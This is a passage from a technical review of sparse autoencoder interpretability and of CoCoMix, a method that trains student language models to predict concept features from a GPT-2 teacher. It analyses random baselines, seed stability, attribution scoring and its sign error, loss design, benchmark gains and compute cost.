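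A feature can also succeed by luck, because the method picks the best of tens of thousands. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing parts of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder's scoring weights. On Gemma 2 2B, with 225 features active, a single feature from a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder reached an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.70 for random directions and 0.65 for random scoring weights. Guessing would give 0.50.

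The 0.65 with random scoring weights is more informative than the result with random decoder directions. A probe reads only activations, so randomizing the decoder directions leaves the trained part of its input unchanged. Randomizing the scoring weights removes that trained part, yet it still gave three quarters of the improvement over guessing. A good probing score for one feature should therefore be compared with a score from random weights before it counts as evidence that training found the concept.

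### Random autoencoders and random models

Korznikov and colleagues made the same comparison for feature names. Their third version let the decoder directions move during training but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its feature names had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. They conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

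That conclusion seems right, but the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions would normally be far less similar, so training can still change a direction substantially under this constraint. The stricter versions, which used random directions or random scoring weights, did much worse on some tests. With random scoring weights, only about 30% of features had names that scored above 0.7. With 160 features active, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the hidden states, the third version explained 79%, and the stricter versions explained about 60%.

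In a separate test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that plain top-K did better than three other designs. They generated 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-K recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all common. When every concept was equally common, top-K recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. They think top-K's strict limit on how many features each input can activate leaves less room for alternative solutions. These results are better evidence for top-K than a low reconstruction error, although the concepts were independent of one another and the autoencoders were given the correct *k*.

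Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-K autoencoders with *k* = 32 on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, feature names scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, particularly the larger ones. Names scored near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

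A random model has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A name like "the word Paris" will then perfectly predict when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high naming score is therefore much more informative when the name describes something that many different words can express.

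### Retraining with another seed

A random seed sets the autoencoder's starting weights. If a feature reflects something in the model, training again with a different seed should produce it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if a single feature in the other run matched both its scoring weights and its decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Some unshared features still had names that described them very well. One feature for articles and other common words in legal language had a detection score of 0.91, but its closest counterpart in the second run had a similarity of 0.27.

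The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), uses a setup close to CoCoMix's. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 top-K autoencoders with 16,384 features on hidden states from GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match for its decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| *k* | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
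|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| 48 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 88.2% |
| 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

Most features are stable at a *k* of 32, the value CoCoMix uses. The share of stable features is probably lower in CoCoMix's own autoencoder, because its dictionary is twice as large and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries.

Features become less stable across seeds as *k* rises, but this does not necessarily contradict the evidence that 32 is too low, because a stable feature can still be wrong. The mixing that a low *k* causes does not depend on the seed, so every run could learn much the same mixture. Agreement between seeds rules out features that depend on the starting weights, but it cannot detect errors that the training objective encourages.

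Unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and the next-token loss still rose much less than when they switched off the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in the names of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. But each run's unstable features, taken together, covered nearly the same part of the hidden-state space. The runs seem to divide a shared region along different axes, so a single unstable feature can carry information even though its exact meaning depends on the random seed.

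This test also distinguished trained models from random ones, but naming did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while many names still scored well.

### Intervening on a feature

Probing and retraining leave open whether the model uses a feature. An intervention changes the feature's activation while the model runs and measures what happens to the output. Paulo and colleagues score a name *z* by how much more probable it seems to a language model after reading text generated with the intervention than after reading ordinary output:

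$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Researchers compare interventions of equal strength because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same few words. That output is easy to describe, but it is weak evidence that the feature matches its name. Intervention also reveals features whose effects are easier to name than the inputs that activate them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the detection score for its name was only 0.6.

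Korznikov and colleagues tested whether interventions could change one fact without changing others. For example, copying the values of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. Fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 when 160 or more features were active. Autoencoders with random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those whose directions were kept near their random starting points matched or beat the fully trained ones. The procedure learns which features to copy, so it can succeed by combining features even if no single feature matches a concept.

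### The July 2026 audit

Bal audited individual features in four steps, from a geometric match to a causal test, using the toy network with 22 well-represented concepts.

1. Find the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to the concept's, ignoring the sign. A similarity of 0.90 or more counts as recovery.
2. Present the concept alone in 500 inputs and check whether the feature ever activates.
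3. Switch the feature off and compare the change in the concept's output with the average change in the others.
4. Turn the feature on when the concept is absent and make the same comparison.

Bal calls a feature causally inert if it never activates in step 2. In the first run, 17 of 22 matches (77%) were causally inert at *k* = 13. The count covers the closest match for every concept, whether or not it passed the 0.90 test, and only about 11% of matches passed at this setting. However, the paper's abstract presents the 17 as features that had passed.

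A second run, with stricter control over the computation, gives a fairer count. At *k* = 4, all 22 concepts passed and 2 matches were inert. At *k* = 13, 18 concepts passed and 3 matches were inert. The pass rate at *k* = 13 rose from 11% to 82% between runs, which shows how much these figures depend on the run and weakens the earlier toy evidence that a *k* of 13 ruins the dictionary.

All five inert matches had the same cause. The toy network stored some concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each pair. One such feature had a similarity of −0.9997 to a concept's direction. It activated every time the opposite concept was present, but never for this one, because feature activations cannot be negative. Switching it off therefore had no effect on the concept. Forcing it to a negative value did produce the concept, with an effect 310 times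 the average effect on the other concepts.

Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring a concept and still work for steering toward it. That holds here, but a matching rule that accounted for the sign would have rejected all five features at step 1. The finding therefore reflects the use of unsigned similarity more than hidden faults in good features. It still matters for training targets, because a concept on the negative side of such a pair has no active feature of its own.

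Bal also audited a public GPT-2 autoencoder, different from the one in CoCoMix, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a matching feature above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 features was inert. With so few cases, the true share of matches that are inert could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. The 76 concepts without a match may matter more, although eight prompts of each kind give only a rough estimate of a concept's direction. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

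### Simpler methods and unknown concepts

Even a correctly named feature may not be the best tool for its concept. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025 in which simpler methods did as well or better. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B did no better than one trained directly on the hidden states. The features also gave no advantage when there were few training examples, or when the data was unbalanced or partly wrong. The test with few examples matters because features could make a concept easier to learn even though they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks.

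AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests concept detection and steering. Four other methods detected its 500 concepts better than the autoencoder did, including logistic regression on the hidden states and asking a language model. In the steering test, the model had to give a fluent and relevant answer that included a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompting and finetuning worked better than amplifying a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority, in response to results like these.

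Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a known concept. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to specify. In one of their examples, researchers looked for features that predicted how many readers engaged with news headlines, named those features, and treated the names as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting. In another, a feature for "rabbit" was active after the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the second line then ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

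The distinction explains the results they discuss, but they base their positive case mainly on two studies. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider known-concept tasks such as steering more important, and cite newer work in which autoencoders do better at these tasks.

Like concept discovery, CoCoMix doesn't start from a list of concepts, so it benefits from a dictionary that covers unlisted ones. In discovery, though, once researchers have a name such as "protests", they can check headlines for protests directly and ignore the feature's activations, so it matters little if the feature missed some. CoCoMix trains on the feature indices themselves, so each miss can become a missing target.

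### What a training target has to pass

If the only aim is a better student, a target needs no name, as long as the student can predict it and it is relevant to predicting the next token. Interventions on the teacher can test this relevance, because they directly measure the effect that an attribution score only estimates. Random baselines would also help. If a student trained on targets from an autoencoder with random scoring weights gained as much as one trained on the usual targets, learned concepts would not be the reason for the gain. Seed stability matters less here because the student's targets come from only one autoencoder, but it becomes important when someone replaces the autoencoder partway through training or compares two students feature by feature.

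People need feature names to inspect what the student is learning, but the usual scores for those names may come from the wrong passages. A feature gets its name from text where it is active, often strongly, while CoCoMix can use a feature as a target where it is weak or outside the top 32. A better test would sample positions where the feature was a target and check whether the name fits the text there.

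Filtering is the most demanding use because it acts on a known concept. Someone might try to remove instructions for making weapons from the targets by deleting every feature with a matching name. Precision determines how much harmless material is also deleted. Feature sensitivity determines how much of the concept the deleted features covered, and probing with annotated texts can find other features that carry it under different names. Even a perfect filter would remove only the extra targets. The student would still learn to predict the next token of the same text, so removing the concept would require filtering the text as well.

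## Turning active features into training targets

CoCoMix's longest training runs cover 200 billion tokens, with four targets per token, for a total of 800 billion targets. That is too many to check by hand, so their quality depends on the attribution score that selects them.

### Scoring by attribution

To score the features at a token, the teacher's upper layers predict the next token from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state. With *P* for the probability they give to the token that actually comes next, a feature's attribution score should be

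$$a_i = p_i \times \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial c_i}$$

The derivative is the change in log *P* per extra unit of the feature. Multiplying it by the pre-activation *p*ᵢ estimates how much the whole feature contributes.

Suppose the text is "The best platform for buying tickets is the" and the next token is "website". Three features might have these values:

| Feature | Pre-activation | Effect on log *P* per unit | Score |
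|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Web addresses | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Buildings | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.24 |

"Purchases" is the strongest feature, but it fits almost any continuation of this sentence, so it does little to make "website" in particular more likely. "Web addresses" is less than half as strong but scores more than four times as high. If the estimate is right, removing this feature would divide the probability of "website" by about 2.5 (*e* to the power 0.9). "Buildings" makes words like "theatre" more likely and "website" less likely, so its score is negative.

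Scoring the whole dictionary is cheap. One backward pass through the teacher's upper layers gives the gradient *g* of log *P* with respect to the reconstructed hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers. The derivative for each feature is then the dot product of *g* with that feature's decoder direction:

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial c_i} = D_i \cdot g$$

Tack and colleagues' formula replaces only the current token's hidden state with its reconstruction and counts only the effect on the next token. An implementation that reconstructs every hidden state in a passage and differentiates the total loss would be simpler, but it would also count a feature's effect on later tokens.

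The targets are also compact. An index below 32,768 fits in two bytes, so four indices take eight bytes per token, compared with 1,536 bytes for the teacher's hidden state at two bytes per value. Someone training several students on the same text could run the teacher once and store the targets.

### The sign of the gradient

The formula in the 2025 preprint has the opposite sign. Tack and colleagues write the formula with the gradient of −log *P*, the teacher's loss, and then select the largest scores. Their overview diagram has the same minus sign. With that sign, the scores in the example would become −0.20, −0.90 and 0.24, and "buildings", the only feature that makes "website" less likely, would rank first.

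This contradicts the stated aim of finding the features that matter most for predicting the correct token. The simplest explanation is a notation error, which dropping the minus sign or selecting the most negative scores would correct. A third-party summary of the 2026 conference paper by Tack and colleagues also has the minus sign, but it has the activation after top-K where the preprint has the pre-activation. The summary is weak evidence about the conference paper because it may contain its own errors.

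The reported gains do not settle which sign the experiments used, because a feature that counts against the true next token still carries information about that token, and the student could learn to use it as a negative clue. The preprint links to released code, and the line that turns the gradient into a ranking should show the sign. That line is worth checking before using the printed equation to reproduce CoCoMix. The rest of this discussion uses log *P*, so a high score means a helpful feature.

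### Features outside the top 32

CoCoMix multiplies each feature's derivative by its pre-activation so that features outside the top 32 can also become targets. Top-K sets these features to zero, but they still have derivatives because the decoder could add some of their directions.

Using pre-activations causes a problem when they are negative. In the earlier example, the hidden state was (3, 0.5, 1), and two features pointed in opposite directions along the first axis, with pre-activations of 3 and −3. If log *P* rises by 1 per unit along that axis, the first feature scores 3 × 1 = 3, and the opposite feature also scores (−3) × (−1) = 3. Both could become targets for the same token, although the concepts they stand for cannot both be present.

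More generally, a feature with a negative pre-activation gets a high score when adding it would make the prediction worse or, with the sign as printed, when adding it would make the prediction better. Setting negative pre-activations to zero before multiplying would prevent this, but the published formula omits this step.

Tack and colleagues do not report what share of the targets came from outside the top 32. The share could be large, since there are more than a thousand features outside the top 32 for each one in it. Much of a student's training might then go toward predicting features that the autoencoder treated as inactive.

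### What a first-order estimate misses

Attribution is a first-order estimate. It measures the slope at one point and assumes that the slope stays the same from zero to the feature's full strength. But the slope of log *P* is not constant. Once the teacher is nearly certain of a token, more evidence for it hardly changes log *P*.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens that would be equally likely without a certain feature. Each unit of the feature adds 1 to the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax converts scores into probabilities), and the feature's pre-activation is 4. If the feature is among the top 32, the correct token has a probability of 98.2%, the slope is 0.018, and the attribution score is 0.07. Switching the feature off would lower the probability to 50% and log *P* by 0.67, so the attribution score underestimates the feature's effect by a factor of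 about nine.

If top-K has dropped the same feature, the probability is 50%, the slope is 0.5 and the score is 2.0. Adding the feature would still raise log *P* by only 0.67, so the estimate is three times too large. The feature scores 28 times as high when top-K has dropped it as when top-K has kept it, even though its pre-activation and true effect are the same. Dropped features tend to have lower pre-activations, which counteracts this bias, but the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly.

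Redundancy has a similar effect. When two features both point strongly to the right token, either one would be enough, so the slope is small for both, and both may be left out of the targets. Attribution also scores each feature separately, so it misses pairs that help only in combination.

Averaging the slope over several strengths between zero and four would correct the estimate in both cases, but a separate average for each feature would need several runs per feature. Switching features off and measuring the change directly takes 32 extra runs through the teacher's upper layers per token for the active features alone. Over billions of tokens, a crude estimate from one backward pass is a reasonable choice. A small sample would be enough to find out how often this estimate and direct measurement give the same four features.

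### A hint about the next token

The score depends on which token comes next, so the same preceding text can produce different targets. Suppose the teacher gives "website" a probability of 60% and "phone" 40%, and each unit of the "web addresses" feature adds 1 to the logit of "website" and nothing to that of "phone". The effect on log *P* is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the next token is "website" and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 if it is "phone", so "web addresses" can become a target only when the next token is "website".

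Weighted by the teacher's own probabilities, these effects average to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The same is true of every feature in every context, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{\partial \log P(x)}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\sum_x P(x) = 0$$

A feature doesn't get a positive average score just because it fits the text so far. It scores well when it favors the token that came next, while an equally relevant feature that favored another token scores badly. Targets chosen by attribution therefore include some information about the next token, whereas targets chosen by activation would describe only the preceding text.

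These targets don't leak the next token to the student, because it predicts them from its own hidden state. That state contains only what the preceding text implies about the next token, and the student's later layers receive the predictions instead of the true targets. When the continuation is uncertain, the student can at best learn how often each feature becomes a target in similar contexts. Ordinary training also uses the next token as a target.

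The hint may add a grouping of tokens. "Website", "site" and "webpage" are separate tokens, but "web addresses" could be a target before any of them, so what the student learns from one can carry over to the others. That would be useful, though less ambitious than teaching the student abstract concepts. It could also explain part of the advantage that Tack and colleagues found for attribution over activation. To test whether the benefit comes from grouping tokens or from teaching abstract concepts, someone could train a student to predict a coarse category of the next token without using a sparse autoencoder.

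### Training the student to predict the targets

A linear layer *M* reads the student's hidden state *s* partway through the network and produces one score for each feature, *z* = *Ms*. A softmax turns these scores into shares *q*ᵢ that add up to 1. The concept loss is the average cross-entropy over the set *I* of four targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in I} \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

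The minimum of this loss is −ln ¼ = ln 4, or about 1.39, rather than zero, because the four shares can add up to at most 1 and their product is largest when each is ¼. A student that spreads its shares evenly over the whole dictionary starts at ln 32,768, or about 10.4. A loss of 1.5 would be close to the best possible.

Uncertainty about the next token raises the lowest loss the student can reach. If two continuations are equally likely and their targets have no features in common, the student does best by giving each of the eight features a share of ⅛, for a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

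The minimum is a constant, so it does not itself affect training. The competition between features does. The gradient of the loss with respect to a target's score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - \frac{1}{4}$$

If the student gives a correct target a share of 0.4, training pushes that share down to make room for the other three. The size of the attribution scores also doesn't affect the loss. A target that scored 0.90 counts as much as one that scored 0.20. Similarly, four targets with tiny scores on a token the teacher already predicted almost perfectly count as much as four targets on a difficult token.

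A separate yes/no loss for each feature would remove the competition. With σ for the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{yes/no}} = -\sum_{i \in I} \ln \sigma(z_i) - \sum_{j \notin I} \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_j)\bigr)$$

Its minimum is zero, since the student can give all four targets a probability near 1 at once. The number of targets could also vary, for example if the target set included every feature with an attribution score above some threshold. The outputs would also be easier to interpret. With two equally likely continuations, each of the eight features would get a probability of 50%, which is its actual chance of being a target.

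This alternative is difficult because each token has four positive labels and 32,764 negative ones. If every probability starts at 50%, the summed loss starts at about 22,700, which would far exceed the next-token loss. Starting each feature at its average rate of 1 in 8,192 lowers the sum to about 40. That is still large, so CoCoMix's weight for the softmax loss would have to change. Tack and colleagues do not report trying it. I think this alternative suits the task better in principle, but the softmax is easier to train and gives an adequate ranking, which is all the next step requires.

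### Inserting the predictions

The student compresses its highest scores into one vector *v*, as wide as its hidden state:

$$v_t = W\,\mathrm{TopK}(z_t) + b'$$

The matrix *W* has one learned column per feature, so *v* is a weighted sum of the columns for the features the student predicted, plus a constant. Inserting these vectors makes the sequence *s*₁, *v*₁, *s*₂, *v*₂ and so on, which doubles the number of vectors the student's remaining layers process.

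A position in this kind of transformer can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Because *v*ₜ comes after *s*ₜ, the position that holds *s*ₜ cannot use it, and the prediction of the next token has to come from the position that holds *v*ₜ. The joint loss accordingly makes each next token depend on all the hidden states and all the inserted vectors up to that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Bigl[-\log f(x_{t+1} \mid s_{\le t}, v_{\le t}) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(t)\Bigr]$$

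Here *f* is the probability that the student's later layers assign. With a weight of 0.1, the concept loss adds about 1.04 to the total loss for a student that spreads its probability evenly, and at least 0.14 for any student.

The next-token loss also trains *M*, because its gradient flows back through *v* to the scores that top-K kept. A score has to both match the teacher's targets and be useful to the later layers. If these goals conflict, a feature's score in the student can drift away from what the feature means in the teacher. The softmax also leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the shares or the concept loss, but it does change *v*, so only the next-token loss controls that level.

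Tack and colleagues used the following settings for the three students. The table's last column gives the number of weights in *M* and in the 32 columns of *W* that a token uses.

| Student | Layers | Width | Layer that predicts features | Layers with the doubled sequence | Added active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | 8 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 17M |
| 386M | 24 | 1,024 | 6 | 18 | 34M |
| 1.38B | 24 | 2,028 | 6 | 18 | 67M |

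The width of 2,028 is probably a misprint for 2,048, since 2,028 does not divide evenly among the model's 16 attention heads. About a quarter of the active weights in the smallest student are used only to predict features and feed them back, compared with about 5% in the largest.

### Attribution in distilled Matryoshka autoencoders

Martin-Linares and Ling use almost the same product of activation and gradient to choose the core features that they carry over between training runs. CoCoMix makes a new choice at every token, but one core has to serve for all tokens. They therefore combine a feature's scores across many tokens, by taking the 99th percentile of the absolute values:

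$$A_j = \mathrm{Quantile}_{0.99}\,\bigl|\,c_j\,(D_j \cdot g)\,\bigr|$$

Here the decoder directions have length one. The absolute value makes the sign of the gradient irrelevant, so the ambiguity in the CoCoMix preprint could not arise. It also changes the ranking in the ticket example, where "buildings" would score 0.24 and move ahead of "purchases" at 0.20. Ranking by absolute value would be a mistake when choosing training targets for a single token, but it makes sense for a core, because a feature that hurts the model's prediction on one token still affects its behavior and may help on another.

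Taking the 99th percentile favors common features. Martin-Linares and Ling chose it because most scores are small and a few are very large, and a high percentile is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. But they use activations after selection, which are zero wherever the feature is inactive. A feature active on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens therefore has a 99th percentile of zero, however important it is on those tokens. The average feature in CoCoMix's autoencoder is active on 0.1% of tokens, so this rule would discard most of the dictionary, including nearly all specific concepts.

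During the repeated training runs, the core features are exempt from top-K selection, so they never compete for places and their scores reflect what they contribute. CoCoMix uses an existing autoencoder, so it could not do this and instead relies on pre-activations to deal with features that lose out in selection. Exempting a core of 197 features is feasible, but exempting all 32,768 would leave no sparsity.

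To check that the core was worth keeping, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another autoencoder with a random core of the same size. The average number of active features in the random core fell toward zero, while the distilled core stayed in use. This is a fairly weak test, because the scoring weights from any trained autoencoder might do better than random ones. The distilled core also improved several SAEBench measures, particularly absorption, although scores for feature names dropped sharply at the smallest values of *k*. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that their attribution score is only a first-order approximation and that switching features off would measure importance more directly. That check would be practical for them because they choose a core once per training run, rather than targets for every token.

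## Judging the gain from training on feature targets

Tack and colleagues tested CoCoMix on students with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters, and trained each size on 20 billion and on 200 billion tokens of OpenWebText. The teacher was always the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. CoCoMix had lower perplexity on OpenWebText than ordinary training in all six comparisons. The margins were small, though, and the vectors that CoCoMix inserts increase the computation per token, so training on fewer tokens does not necessarily reduce total computation.

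### Three students and two lengths of training

The baseline at both lengths was a model trained only to predict the next token. At 20 billion tokens, Tack and colleagues added a second baseline, knowledge distillation, in which the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With *P* for the teacher's probabilities and *f* for the student's, its loss is

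$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\log f(x_{t+1}) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, f)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The baselines have wider hidden states than CoCoMix (624 numbers instead of 512 in the smallest student), which gives them the same number of active weights.

These are the results at 20 billion tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense.

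| Student | Measure | Next token | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | OpenWebText perplexity | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 69M | LAMBADA perplexity | 107.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 69M | WikiText perplexity | 52.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 69M | Average perplexity | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 69M | Average accuracy | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386M | OpenWebText perplexity | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 386M | LAMBADA perplexity | 26.3 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
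| 386M | WikiText perplexity | 29.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| 386M | Average perplexity | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 386M | Average accuracy | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38B | OpenWebText perplexity | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.38B | LAMBADA perplexity | 16.6 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| 1.38B | WikiText perplexity | 25.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 1.38B | Average perplexity | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.38B | Average accuracy | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

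The logarithm of perplexity is the average next-token loss. On OpenWebText, CoCoMix lowered that loss by 0.024 in the smallest student, 0.025 in the middle one and 0.028 in the largest. The benefit therefore did not shrink as the students became larger than their teacher.

At 200 billion tokens, CoCoMix lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.7 on OpenWebText, 1.0 to 1.5 on LAMBADA and 0.2 to 1.4 on WikiText, depending on the student's size. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 5.7 points in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell by 0.5 points in the other. The 21.5% figure comes from the largest student, which reached the baseline's final perplexity on OpenWebText with about 43 billion fewer tokens.

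That figure may slightly understate the saving. The learning rate falls throughout training, and models usually improve as it falls. CoCoMix's learning rate at 157 billion tokens was still about twice its final value, while the baseline was measured at the end of its schedule. A CoCoMix run scheduled to end there would probably have done a little better.

OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens, so a run of 200 billion tokens goes through it about 22 times. CoCoMix therefore saved about five repeat passes through the same text. Feature targets might help partly by keeping the student from memorising pages it has seen many times. This can't be the whole explanation, because CoCoMix was also ahead at 20 billion tokens, after about two passes.

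### Where the gains lie

The 386-million-parameter student had the largest relative gain over ordinary training, with average perplexity about 2.8 points lower. Perplexity was 7.0 points lower on LAMBADA, 0.8 on WikiText and 0.4 on OpenWebText, so LAMBADA accounts for about 85% of the improvement. Loss on LAMBADA was 0.31 lower, about four times the reduction in the smaller and the larger student. Nothing in the method explains why a middle-sized student should gain so much more. After 200 billion tokens, the gain on LAMBADA was at most 1.5 points at any size.

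LAMBADA scores can change a lot for minor reasons. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, added two ordinary layers to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Perplexity on OpenWebText barely changed, from 16.01 to 15.89, but perplexity on one version of LAMBADA fell from 74.8 to 62.5. Making the same change to a smaller model barely affected its score on that version of LAMBADA.

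The accuracy gain at 1.38 billion parameters is similarly concentrated. The gain averages one point across five tests, or 5.0 points in total, and 3.0 of those points come from WinoGrande. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so the baseline's score of 50.0% is what guessing would give. The public validation set has 1,267 questions, so the 3.0-point gap comes to 38 questions, and a model that only guessed would typically score within 1.4 points of 50%. Without WinoGrande, the averages are 48.9% for CoCoMix, 48.4% for ordinary training and 48.3% for distillation.

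Tack and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes single runs as the prevailing practice in research on scaling laws and data mixing, because pretraining is expensive. With single runs, though, accuracy differences of about a point are hard to interpret. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the gain from a different pretraining method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three random seeds, and the baseline's score varied by 1.6 points. Those models had 3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the problem. An average over five tests should vary less than a single test, but one pair of runs probably still couldn't establish a one-point gain.

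The perplexity result on OpenWebText is more dependable because it averages over a very large number of predictions and because CoCoMix had lower perplexity at every model size and both training lengths.

### The cost of the inserted vectors

In the two larger students, the inserted vectors double the number of positions in 18 of the 24 layers. Compared with an unmodified network of the same width, the work per token is

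$$\frac{6 + 2 \times 18}{24} = 1.75$$

times as much. The baselines are wider than CoCoMix, which narrows the gap. The table below is an estimate from the published widths and numbers of layers, with the largest student's width taken as 2,048. It counts each weight every time the network applies it to a token, and leaves out the cost of comparing positions in attention.

| Student | Baseline, weights applied per token | CoCoMix, weights applied per token | Ratio |
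|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | 69M | 80M | 1.17 |
| 386M | 385M | 614M | 1.59 |
| 1.38B | 1,371M | 2,284M | 1.67 |

The largest student needed 78.5% as many tokens as the baseline, so reaching the same perplexity took about 1.67 × 0.785 = 1.31 times the baseline's compute. Attention over the longer sequence raises this to about 1.35, and running the teacher brings it close to 1.4. Someone with plenty of text and limited hardware would have reached the same perplexity with less compute through ordinary training. CoCoMix makes more sense when text is scarcer than compute. The inserted vectors also stay in the finished model, so it takes more compute to run.

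The smallest student looks better by this measure. A third-party summary of the conference paper by Tack and colleagues lists 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations for ordinary training on 20 billion tokens and 3.37 × 10¹⁸ for CoCoMix, a ratio of 1.17, which matches the estimate above. According to the same summary, CoCoMix matched a 200-billion-token baseline after 141 billion tokens, but the summary doesn't include the student's size for that comparison. If this was the smallest student, CoCoMix used about 18% less compute than the baseline.

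The match with the estimate suggests that these figures leave out the teacher, which is a large omission for a small student. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight and a training step about six. Running GPT-2 once over the text therefore costs

$$\frac{2 \times 124}{6 \times 69} \approx 60\%$$

as much as training the smallest baseline, before the partial backward pass that attribution requires. For the largest student the same calculation gives 3%. Storing the targets and reusing them would spread the teacher's cost over several students.

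CoCoMix lowered the loss by a similar amount in all three students, but its estimated compute rose with student size, from 1.17 to 1.67 times the baseline's. Some of the benefit in the larger students may therefore come from the extra compute.

### Pause tokens

A pause token is a learned vector with no information about the text. It gives the model an extra position to compute in before it predicts the next token. Tack and colleagues inserted one for every token, at the same layer where CoCoMix inserts its vectors, to keep computation comparable, though CoCoMix used slightly less.

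At 69 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, the pause-token model had a perplexity of 25.1 according to the third-party summary, compared with 25.3 for ordinary training and 24.7 for CoCoMix. Taken at face value, these figures imply that extra positions account for about a third of CoCoMix's improvement and feature targets for the rest. A pause-token model trained with distillation also did worse than CoCoMix.

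This is good evidence that the targets contribute something beyond computation, but it covers only the student for which CoCoMix adds the least. Tack and colleagues report no such comparison at 1.38 billion parameters, the size that the 21.5% figure comes from. The preprint's abstract lists pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix outperforms, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version mentions only ordinary training and distillation. The change may be purely editorial, since the third-party summary of the conference version still includes the pause-token result.

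### Learning from a weaker teacher

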